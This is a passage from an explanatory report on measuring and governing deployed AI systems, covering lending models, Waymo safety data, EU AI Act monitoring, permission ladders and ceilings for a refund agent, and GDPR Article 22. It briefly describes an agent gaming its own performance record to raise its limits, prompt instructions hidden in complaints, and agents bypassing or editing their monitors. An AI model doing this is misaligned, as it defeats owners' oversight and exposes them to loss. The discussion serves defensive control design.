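At the ordinary interest rate, 4% of these borrowers would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest they are charged, which adds half a point to the default rate. The lender starts with a prediction of 4% and sees 6% default. It retrains the model to predict 6% and sees 7%, then 7.5%, and so on towards 8%, where the prediction and the default rate are equal. The model then appears to be perfectly accurate, although the lender's surcharge causes half of the defaults.

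Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this subject *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the much older worry behind it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. Other scholars later replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The 8% in the example is a forecast of this kind. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for methods that produce models suited to the conditions those models create, as retraining alternates with changes in people's behaviour.

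*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however much the predictions influence events, but also shows, more importantly for a deployer, that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. The lender's prediction that 8% of borrowers will default is accurate, but everyone would be better off if only 4% did. The lender would discover this only by charging the ordinary rate to a random group of borrowers with the same scores and seeing 4% of them default instead of 8%.

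Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome, which makes an accurate model look inaccurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of medicine, where doctors predict an illness to prevent it. Suppose the lender calls 100 borrowers with a 30% predicted risk and offers them smaller instalments, and only 10 default. An analyst who sees 10% instead of 30% may conclude that the model overestimates risk and retrain it. The new model would rate such borrowers as safe, so the lender would stop calling them and defaults would rise again. The lender should record who got a call and, if it isn't sure that the calls help, leave out a few borrowers chosen at random.

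### When activity passes for results

An AI system's actions are much easier to count than their results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the difference between the two using data on more than 100,000 software developers. They compared developers who had adopted AI coding tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

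| Measure | Change after adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +180% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |

A company that judged the tools by commits would think its developers had become almost three times as productive, but they released only 30% more software. Releasing more software may not lead to more use either. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They attribute the shrinking effect mainly to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes.

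The developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so part of the effect could reflect differences between the developers, although the groups had followed similar trends beforehand and tests with non-AI tools supported the design. The study also couldn't measure software quality directly. A 30% rise in releases is still a substantial gain, so the tools do appear to help, but the paper shows that two figures for the same tools can differ widely even when both are reported honestly.

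### Measuring an agent's results

An agent produces many such counts, and its owner can easily pick the wrong one. Here are five for the shop's agent, which handles the 6,500 monthly requests for €50 or less.

| Measure | One month | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 6,500 requests closed | Wrong decisions, which count as completed too |
| Reversals | Staff reversed 45 of the agent's 1,500 refusals | Mistakes that nobody reviewed |
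| Complaints | 130 | Customers who gave up |
| Near misses | 25 blocked attempts to pay more than €50 | Errors that the block doesn't cover |
| Losses | 100 wrongful refunds, costing €3,000 | Undetected fraud, and money the shop wrongly kept |

The agent scores perfectly on the first measure. The loss figure is a better measure, but it leaves out customers' losses. To estimate those, an employee could investigate 150 of the 1,500 refusals, chosen at random. If 12 of them (8%) were wrong, the agent wrongly refuses about 120 customers a month, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 200. At €30 each, these customers lose about €3,600 a month, more than the shop does. This check costs far less than the loan trial, because the shop can investigate a refusal afterwards and still pay the customer. The overturn rate among customers who appeal is a different measure and has its own problems.

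Near misses are worth counting because they are more common than losses and come earlier, but they are hard to interpret. If blocked payments rise from 25 to 50, the agent may have become worse, customers may have started asking for more, or the shop may have started logging attempts it used to ignore.

All these counts need a denominator. If the shop's requests double and complaints rise from 130 to 200, the complaint rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. The denominator must also cover the same events as the count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided recorded incidents involving self-driving cars by miles driven and got 1.67 per million, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The paper rightly warns against relying on this comparison. The incidents included near misses and software faults that no human driver would report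 to the police, and they came from several jurisdictions, while the mileage covered only California.

### How much exposure rare harms need

The measurement of rare harm from AI systems is most developed for self-driving cars, because police records and a large human comparison group are available. The latest comparison from the robotaxi company Waymo, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) describes the study as the company's own research and reports that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted it after peer review.

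The comparison group was human drivers in the same four areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers weighted the human crash rates to match the places, days and hours in which Waymo's cars drove.

| Crashes involving | Difference from human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| An airbag deployment | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

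The interval is widest for the most serious crashes because there are so few of them.

The weighting matters a good deal. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4am, when Waymo does an unusually large share of its driving. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall average. Without the weighting, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would have been about 69% to 75%, so a careless comparison can understate a system's safety as well as overstate it.

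Waymo employs the people who assessed its cars and supplies the mileage, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund. They still relied on Waymo's mileage but judged the crashes themselves. They read 736 reports from several companies and set aside 78% as too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. This was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with an interval of 60% to 75%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo also had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the general driving population over 25.3 million miles.

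Dividing the data by city or crash type leaves few crashes to compare. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes over a distance that Collision Repair Mag reports as about 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, and its true rate for these crashes could be anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher than that of human drivers.

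Injury figures also need careful interpretation, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes involving driverless and human-driven cars cause an injury. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the car drives better.

Fatal crashes are still rarer, at one for every 45 million miles among human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. A fleet with the same rate would have a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one. Under the formula for zero events, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than those drivers. Waymo has now passed 220 million miles, but Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that fatal crashes are still too rare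 for a direct comparison.

Few deployers have this much exposure. If the shop worries about a disastrous error that might happen once in 100,000 payments, it would need 300,000 payments without one to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. The agent pays 5,000 refunds a month without approval, so this would take five years, and the agent would surely change in the meantime. The shop can't wait that long for evidence, so it has to rely on blocking the payment to prevent harms of this kind.

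### What the AI Act requires after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, in the chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. They must use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the system's risks. Providers must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Financial institutions can build the plan into the systems that financial services law already requires of them.

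Article 72 leaves most of the choices in this section to the provider. It names no outcome, date, comparison group or acceptable degree of uncertainty. It also requires providers to evaluate compliance, which is different from measuring whether people fared well. A lender could report the default rate on its approved loans every quarter, and the article wouldn't clearly oblige it to find out what happened to the people it refused. A provider that sells its model to banks also depends on them for repayment data, and the article refers only to data that deployers "may" provide.

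The European Commission originally had to lay down a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. A Council of the EU document describes removing the prescribed plan as offering more flexibility. This flexibility is sensible to the extent that a credit model and a medical device need different measurements, but it also lets a provider choose weak ones.

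Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists Article 72 as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI systems in Annex I products, but the requirements they are supposed to monitor don't start for those systems until August 2028. The requirements start for the lender in December 2027, three months after the guidance is due. Defaults on its loans take two years to show, so to have a full set of results by then, it would have had to begin with loans made in December 2025.

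The Omnibus removes one obstacle to measurement. To discover a disparity like the one in the healthcare tool, a deployer has to know which group people belong to, but EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. According to the recitals in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems may now process such data to detect and correct bias, as providers already could, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

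## Raising and lowering permissions on the results

The owner of the online shop wants to let her agent pay refunds of up to €200 instead of €50. She could raise the limit tomorrow and see what it costs, or raise it in stages using a *permission ladder*. Each step lets the agent do a little more without approval, and the deployer decides beforehand what evidence will move the agent up or back down.

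The ladder doesn't have to cover everything the agent does. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes three settings users can choose for each action: always allow, ask for approval, or block. The shop could always let the agent read orders, always block it from changing a customer's bank details, and use the ladder only for refunds.

### A ladder for the refund agent

The owner first decides what average loss per refund she can accept. If 1% of refunds are wrong and each wrong one costs €50, she loses an average of €0.50 per refund. A wrong refund of €200 costs four times as much, so she needs an error rate of 0.25% to keep the same average loss.

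| Step | What the agent may pay without approval | Error rate to rule out | Checked refunds needed, with no errors | The same, with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; an employee approves every refund | – | – | – |
| 2 | Up to €50 | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 3 | Up to €100 | 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 4 | Up to €200 | 0.25% | 1,197 | 1,896 |

The numbers come from the sampling formula for finding misconduct, at 95% confidence. If the shop finds no errors, it needs to check about six refunds for every euro of the limit. A single error raises that number by more than half.

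Only refunds in the new price range count as evidence for steps 3 and 4. The agent drafts these refunds and an employee approves them. If half of the 1,200 monthly requests between €50 and €200 are for €100 or less, the shop needs at least one month to collect the evidence for step 3 and at least two for step 4.

The agent wouldn't pass step 2 today. Its error rate on small refunds is 2%, which gives it about one chance in 400 of getting through 299 checks without an error. The owner may accept the loss at €50, but she should improve the agent before she raises the limit, perhaps by making it confirm that the goods have come back. She then has to start the count again, because the earlier results came from a different version of the agent.

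She should also fix the number of checks in advance. If she plans for 299 but extends the test to 473 after finding one error, an agent with a 1% error rate gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. A strict test also holds back some good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, well within the standard for €200, has only a 30% chance of getting through 1,197 refunds without a mistake.

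### What counts as a checked refund

An employee's approval is weak evidence that a refund was right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. The agent asked them to approve its actions one at a time, and the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

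If the shop's employees noticed errors at the same rate, an agent with a 1% error rate would receive 299 approvals without an objection two times out of three. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so employees who are spending the shop's money may be more careful. The owner should still have someone compare the refunds with the warehouse's records of returned goods instead of only counting approvals.

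People might also review requests more carefully if she sent them fewer. Users of the coding agent rejected 3% of its requests to carry out single actions but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Some of that difference must arise because plans leave more room for disagreement, but a person who reviews ten difficult refunds a day will probably read them more closely than one who reviews 200 easy ones.

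### Why good results on small refunds don't carry over

The agent has no track record on refunds above €50. These may involve furniture and electronics instead of lamps, with serial numbers, part returns and warranties that the agent has rarely handled.

Measuring small and large refunds together can hide a high error rate on the large ones. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of small refunds wrong and 5% of large ones. If the shop checks 950 small refunds and 50 large ones, it should expect about seven errors, or 0.7%. That looks safely below 1%, even though the error rate on large refunds is well above it.

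The higher limit may also attract more cheating, especially once customers learn that no employee looks at the request. So even after 1,197 clean refunds that an employee checked, the owner can't be sure how the agent will do alone. She could start by letting the agent pay a random tenth of the refunds in the new range. This puts at most about €14,400 a month at risk instead of €144,000, and she can compare the results with those for refunds that employees still approve.

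### A policy that lowers faster than it raises

Lowering a permission needs less evidence than raising one. If the owner lowers the limit by mistake, some customers wait a day for an employee, whereas raising it by mistake loses her money until someone notices. Likewise, when unusually many borrowers miss their first payment, the lender can immediately send more applications to loan officers, without waiting two years for the default figures. But it shouldn't give the model more authority just because the first payments arrived on time.

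Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a policy with this asymmetry, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy. At regular intervals, the policy takes ratings of the agent's trust (T), stability (S) and current risk (R), each between 0 and 1, and combines them into a score:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R.

Five cut-offs (0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80) divide the scores into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. At each interval, the software then does the following:

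1. It calculates the new score and the change since the previous one.
2. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10, it lowers the agent at once to the level that matches the new score, unless the agent is already at or below that level. It also sets a counter of good readings to zero.
3. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, it adds one to the counter. When the counter reaches three, it raises the agent by one level and sets the counter back to zero.
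4. In all other cases, it leaves the level alone and sets the counter to zero.

For an agent at level 2, which covers scores from 0.35 up to 0.50, a reading must reach 0.55 to count as good. If T = 0.80, S = 0.70 and R = 0.25, the score is 0.40 + 0.21 − 0.05 = 0.56, so the reading counts as good.

| Reading | Score | Change | Counter | Agent's level | Level that matches the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
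| Start | 0.48 | – | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.56 | +0.08 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.57 | +0.01 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.58 | +0.01 | 3, then 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.46 | −0.12 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.39 | −0.07 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agent needs three good readings to gain a level and loses it after one bad reading. Its score then falls to the bottom of the scale, but the agent stays at level 2 because no single drop is larger than 0.10.

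An agent also cannot rise to level 5, the top level, because that requires a score of 0.85 and perfect ratings (T = 1, S = 1, R = 0) give only 0.80.

### How the policy did in simulation

Shihab and colleagues ran the policy on 100 artificial histories, each 100 intervals long. In every history, the agent's ratings suddenly got worse at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. The main comparison was with a symmetric policy, which needs three consecutive readings to move the agent in either direction.

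The Trust-Responsive policy reduced the agent's authority in the same interval as the drop, while the symmetric policy took two intervals longer. Once the recovery began, the Trust-Responsive policy took 10.72 intervals on average to raise the agent's authority again, compared with 17.14 for the symmetric policy. The Trust-Responsive policy was faster in 34 of the 99 histories in which both policies raised authority again, and the two were equally fast in the other 65.

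These averages measure the time to the first step up, not the time until the agent regained its old level. An agent that has fallen further needs a lower score for its first step, so the comparison may favour the policy that cut deeper. After the recovery began, 55.5% of the faster policy's increases went to agents whose trust rating was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric policy.

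The researchers then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted in how many of the 20 intervals before the recovery the agent had more authority than its score justified.

| How the decline arrived | Trust-Responsive policy | Symmetric policy | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
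| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When the score fell gradually, the Trust-Responsive policy was hardly better than doing nothing, and in the two slowest cases it was slightly worse. The policy reacts to how fast the score falls rather than how low it is. This is a serious weakness for a refund desk, where customers may discover the agent's vulnerabilities one at a time.

All of these data are synthetic. A random-number generator produced the ratings, no real agent took part, and the six levels had no permissions attached. Shihab and colleagues chose the weights and cut-offs rather than fitting them to observations. The results show how the rule behaves on certain patterns of numbers, and nobody can convert 10.72 intervals into days at the shop. A real deployer would also need a source for the trust rating. If the shop learns of a wrong refund only when the customer fails to return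 the goods three weeks later, even a rule that lowers permissions immediately after a bad rating would act three weeks after the mistake.

The policy can also give agents with identical current ratings different permission levels, depending on their histories. In earlier work, the researchers examined 50 sets of readings at which such agents could be three levels apart. A deployer would find it hard to explain why one agent may pay €200 and another in the same condition may pay nothing.

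Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that depends on the level of the score, though they haven't tested it. The shop could add a similar trigger by having an employee check 100 random refunds between €50 and €200 each week, and requiring approval for that range again if two or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 0.25%, chance alone would bring the approval requirement back a little more than once a year. If the rate rose to 3%, however slowly, the check would have about an 80% chance of catching it in the first week at that rate. A single payment above the limit should stop the agent immediately, because it means the block has failed.

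### Earned autonomy and the fixed ceiling

There are good reasons to let an agent earn more authority. A fixed limit is either too high for an untested agent or too low for a proven one. Employees who have to approve everything stop reading the requests. A record of the agent's own checked refunds is also better evidence of how it performs in the shop than any benchmark its provider has published.

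Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept most of this. They object to only one part of it, which is letting good performance raise the outermost limit. In their model, the owner fixes three things when she gives an agent authority: a ceiling B, which is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under this grant; the smaller set of effects it may have at the start; and a list of changes that the grant can survive. Later, the software may propose a new set, P_prop. The agent then gets

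P = P_prop ∩ B,

that is, only what lies in both sets. Zhang and Zhang call this step a clamp.

B is a *permission ceiling*, a limit on the agent's authority that only a new grant from the owner can raise, however well the agent performs. The software can lower the agent's authority at any time and can raise it within the ceiling if the evidence is good enough. Suppose the ceiling allows refunds of up to €200 to the card that the customer paid with. After a good month, the software proposes allowing refunds of up to €300 to any bank account or card. The clamp reduces this to refunds of up to €200 to the original card.

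Zhang and Zhang prove that every protected effect the agent has, such as a payment, lies within a ceiling that a person issued. The theorem rests on four assumptions, and each could fail at the shop:

- **Every protected action passes through a monitor.** An agent that also knows the password for the payment company's website can pay without the monitor.
- **An action does no more than the monitor has verified.** If the payment service starts adding a €10 voucher to every refund, the real effect is larger than the one the monitor approved.
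- **All authority in use, including any that the agent passes on to another agent, stays within a ceiling.** A helper agent with its own unlimited payment account would break this.
- **The monitor is outside the agent's control.** It fails if the agent can edit the file that contains its limit.

The proof uses a chain of nested sets. The action's effects lie within the verified request, the request lies within the agent's current authority, and the clamp keeps that authority within B. The mathematics is easy once the assumptions hold, so most of the work is in making them true. Zhang and Zhang describe their paper as a formalisation and haven't measured how such a system would perform in practice.

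The guarantee also applies only to the size of each refund. A thousand wrong refunds of €180 would each be within the ceiling but would cost €180,000 in total. The owner should therefore also limit total refunds. At the higher limit, the agent might pay €294,000 a month, or about €9,800 a day, so a cap of €12,000 a day would leave some room for busy days.

### Evidence that an agent can produce itself

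Suppose the shop's software raises the agent's limit as the agent marks more refunds as correct. The agent can then raise its own limit by marking more of them. Even if someone else does the marking, the agent could improve its record by declining every doubtful request, or by splitting one €200 refund into ten of €20 so that it counts as ten correct refunds. The agent could do this without planning to gain power. A fraudster who hides instructions in a complaint could also cause it to behave this way.

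Zhang and Zhang formally conclude from this that if an agent can produce the evidence for every step by its own behaviour, the owner can be sure only of the limit at the highest step, not the one at the agent's current step. If an agent may pay €50 today but can raise that limit to €200 by itself, its guaranteed limit is €200. If the last step removes all limits, as in some schemes for earned autonomy, there is no guarantee.

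A tighter guarantee requires at least one condition for moving up that the agent can't control. Zhang and Zhang's examples include a person's signature, an outside attestation, a waiting period and an evaluation that the agent can't run on itself. At the shop, an employee could draw the sample and compare it with the warehouse's records, without the agent knowing which refunds she had picked. This rules out invented results, but an agent could still behave well only until it has the higher limit. The 1,197 clean refunds should therefore raise the agent's limit only up to a ceiling that the owner could afford to let it reach.

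The record of good performance will influence the owner when she decides on a new ceiling, and it should. But she is answerable for the decision, and she can also consider things the record doesn't contain, such as whether she could ever recover a €1,000 refund from a fraudster. The ceiling works as a separate limit only if she is sometimes prepared to refuse an increase, because otherwise reaching the target count is enough to raise it.

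Zhang and Zhang also notice that an agent's authority tends to rise towards the ceiling and stay there, because the agent keeps permissions it has earned even when it doesn't need them. They suggest letting unused permissions lapse. If the shop's agent has paid nothing above €100 for three months, the owner could withdraw its permission to make such payments until there is a use for it. The agent could earn the permission back, so this lowers the everyday risk without lowering the guaranteed limit.

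### Changes that cancel earlier evidence

A record of 1,197 clean refunds is evidence about a particular agent doing a particular job. *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, its tools, and the environment where it runs. The agent's behaviour depends on all four, so a change in any of them can make an old record misleading. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that should prompt a deployer to reassess the agent. The table applies them to the shop.

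| What changes | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The provider replaces the model | Approve refunds again until the new version has its own record |
| Tools | The agent can now pay into bank accounts | Require approval for the new kind of payment |
| Delegation | A second agent starts to assess photographs of damage | Give it access to the photographs and nothing else |
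| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting refunds to paying them | Treat payment as a separate permission |
| Trusted content | The agent stores a customer's message as a standing rule | Remove it, and review what may enter the memory |
| Enforcement | An update switches off the approval check | Stop payments until the check works again |

A change of task is easy to overlook, because the model, tools and instructions may all stay the same. If an agent moves from drafting refunds to paying them, its mistakes lose money instead of creating work for an employee, but a deployer that compares only the list of tools before and after would see no difference.

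Not every change should cancel the agent's record. If the shop suspended the agent whenever anything in its files changed, it would have to start a new record after correcting a spelling mistake. Zhang and Zhang propose that the owner decide in advance which kinds of change leave the permission in place. This is sensible, though she has to guess which changes matter. After a small change to the instructions, she could rerun a few hundred old requests and look for differences, but a new model would need a new record.

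If the provider replaces the model every three months and the shop needs at least two months to collect records of 1,197 new refunds between €100 and €200, the agent will have its full limit for at most a third of the time. The owner may then be tempted to skip the checks. If the old version is still available, a better solution is to let it keep paying refunds while the new version drafts answers to the same requests. This records how the new version handles real requests and doesn't delay any customer.

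### How users extend permissions in practice

Most people who use agents have no set steps for raising or lowering an agent's permissions. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, experienced users let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users did. The increase was gradual, which is consistent with users slowly coming to trust the agent. But manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked.

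In Anthropic's data on software its customers had built, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic gives two likely explanations for the difference: approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks.

These figures measure how much people trusted the agent, not whether it deserved that trust. A user may stop checking because he has seen no mistakes or because he is tired of clicking. The study does report the agent's success rate among Anthropic's own staff. It doubled on their hardest tasks between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This may well be true of its engineers'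 work, but a success rate doesn't show how much damage the failures did.

The arrangement the study describes is already out of date. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. A new user therefore starts with about as few approval requests as an experienced user used to choose, and the evidence for allowing this comes from tests of the product rather than the user's own experience.

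Auto mode lowers the agent's permissions by going back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so users who want to go ahead with one must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

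Anthropic reports better outcomes with auto mode. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that its safety software had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results are useful because they measure harm and not just habits, but they come from the company that sells the product. The flagged sessions weren't a random sample, a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The figures also don't include how often the classifier blocked something harmless.

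### Certificates and permits

An outside body could decide how much autonomy an agent may have. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and environment. The five levels depend on the user's role, from an operator who directs the work, through a collaborator, a consultant and an approver, to an observer who only watches. The shop's owner is an observer for refunds up to €50, and her staff are approvers above that. A certificate would provide the kind of evidence Zhang and Zhang want, which the agent can't produce itself. But a certifier who had tested the agent elsewhere wouldn't know this shop's customers, so the owner would still need her own record.

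California already runs a permit system of this kind for driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. It must log 50,000 test miles in each phase for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

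These distances can't establish that a car is safe. By the formula for zero events, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 60 per million miles, roughly 15 times the rate of the human drivers in the insurers' study of Waymo. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* therefore also requires a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and records of collisions, hard braking and other problems during testing. The miles must cover the whole *operational design domain*, meaning the places, roads and conditions in which the vehicle will drive. This is the same principle as counting only refunds between €100 and €200 towards the €200 limit.

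A manufacturer needs a new approval before it moves to a different level of automation, drives in a new area or on a new type of road, adds a vehicle model, changes its operating hours, or removes a restriction such as one on bad weather. It also needs one to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the approved figure. The increase is always measured from the speed in the permit, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by raising the speed in small steps. For most vehicles, the application for a change requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. The list doesn't include a new version of the driving software alone, which Zhang and Zhang would probably regard as a gap.

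The regulator can also lower a manufacturer's permissions without suspending them, by reducing the number of vehicles in an area, limiting the places, road types, weather or hours in which they drive, or requiring a test driver or support staff on board. For suspensions and many restrictions, it normally gives 30 days' written notice, but it can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard or the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information. The manufacturer can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the measure stays in force in the meantime. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem, whereas under the Trust-Responsive policy a run of good readings is enough.

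Manufacturers supply most of the evidence about their own vehicles, but some comes from the police. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that, since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. The shop's owner also gets outside evidence from customers' complaints and the payment company's disputes, which reach her whether or not the agent has recorded a problem.

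## What affected people can demand by law

A customer can complain to the shop about its agent, and a refused applicant can write to the lender, but the law determines whether the company has to answer. Most laws on automated decisions protect only people who face a decision with serious consequences, and some apply only if no human took a real part in the decision. The applicant whose file contains someone else's court judgment will usually find a law that helps her, but someone whom an agent harms incidentally will have a much harder time finding one.

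### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a company makes about a person solely by automated processing of personal data, if the decisions have a legal effect on her or affect her in a similarly serious way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly agreed to it. When the company relies on a contract or on her agreement, she can have one of its employees intervene, give her side and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

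Under Article 15 she can also ask for her data and for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. The company has one month to act on a request, or three if the request is complex. National data protection authorities enforce these rules and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. She can also sue for compensation.

The right doesn't cover decisions that have minor effects or that a human really took part in. It also doesn't cover companies, so a small firm refused a loan can't use it.

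### Two judgments on credit scores

SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, sells scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

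The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while the agency that could explain it would have no duty to. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company needs a valid ground before it decides, whether or not anyone objects.

In the second case, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her creditworthiness as too low. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula doesn't meet that requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show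 it to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

If the lender told the refused applicant that her estimate would have been 0.94 without the court judgment, she would notice the mistake at once. But the lender might instead tell her that she would have got the loan with €300 more income a month. That could be true and clear, but she still wouldn't know about the judgment. She should therefore ask for a copy of her data, with their sources, as well as the explanation.

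### How much human involvement removes the right

The main dispute over Article 22 is about the word "solely". On a narrow reading, the article does not cover a decision if a human was involved at any step. The lender could then have an officer spend 20 seconds opening and confirming each of its 4,000 refusals a year. This would take about 22 hours, and none of the 4,000 people would have a right to human intervention, even though nobody had seriously considered their cases.

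The EU's data protection authorities rejected this reading in their 2018 joint guidelines. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Courts have also looked at what the human actually did. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its employees took part in the process, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found their role little more than symbolic.

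A broad reading has drawbacks too. If a 20-second review is too short and the lender needs 15 minutes for each refusal, it has to pay for 1,000 hours of review. It may also not know whether its reviews are good enough until a court rules on them. And if the law treated every small automated choice as a decision, the shop would owe reasons and a human reviewer to the 1,500 customers a month whose refunds its agent declines. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take 250 hours a month.

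The requirement of a serious effect reduces this burden by excluding most €30 refunds. A lender with a valid ground for automating also only has to review the refusals that people contest. Reviewing 200 appeals a year at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours. The broad reading therefore seems better for loans, although needing a valid ground for automating is still a real burden on lenders.

SCHUFA supports the broad reading but doesn't settle the matter. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the Court didn't say how much work a loan officer has to do when the lender calculates the score itself.

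### Where the reform of Article 22 stands

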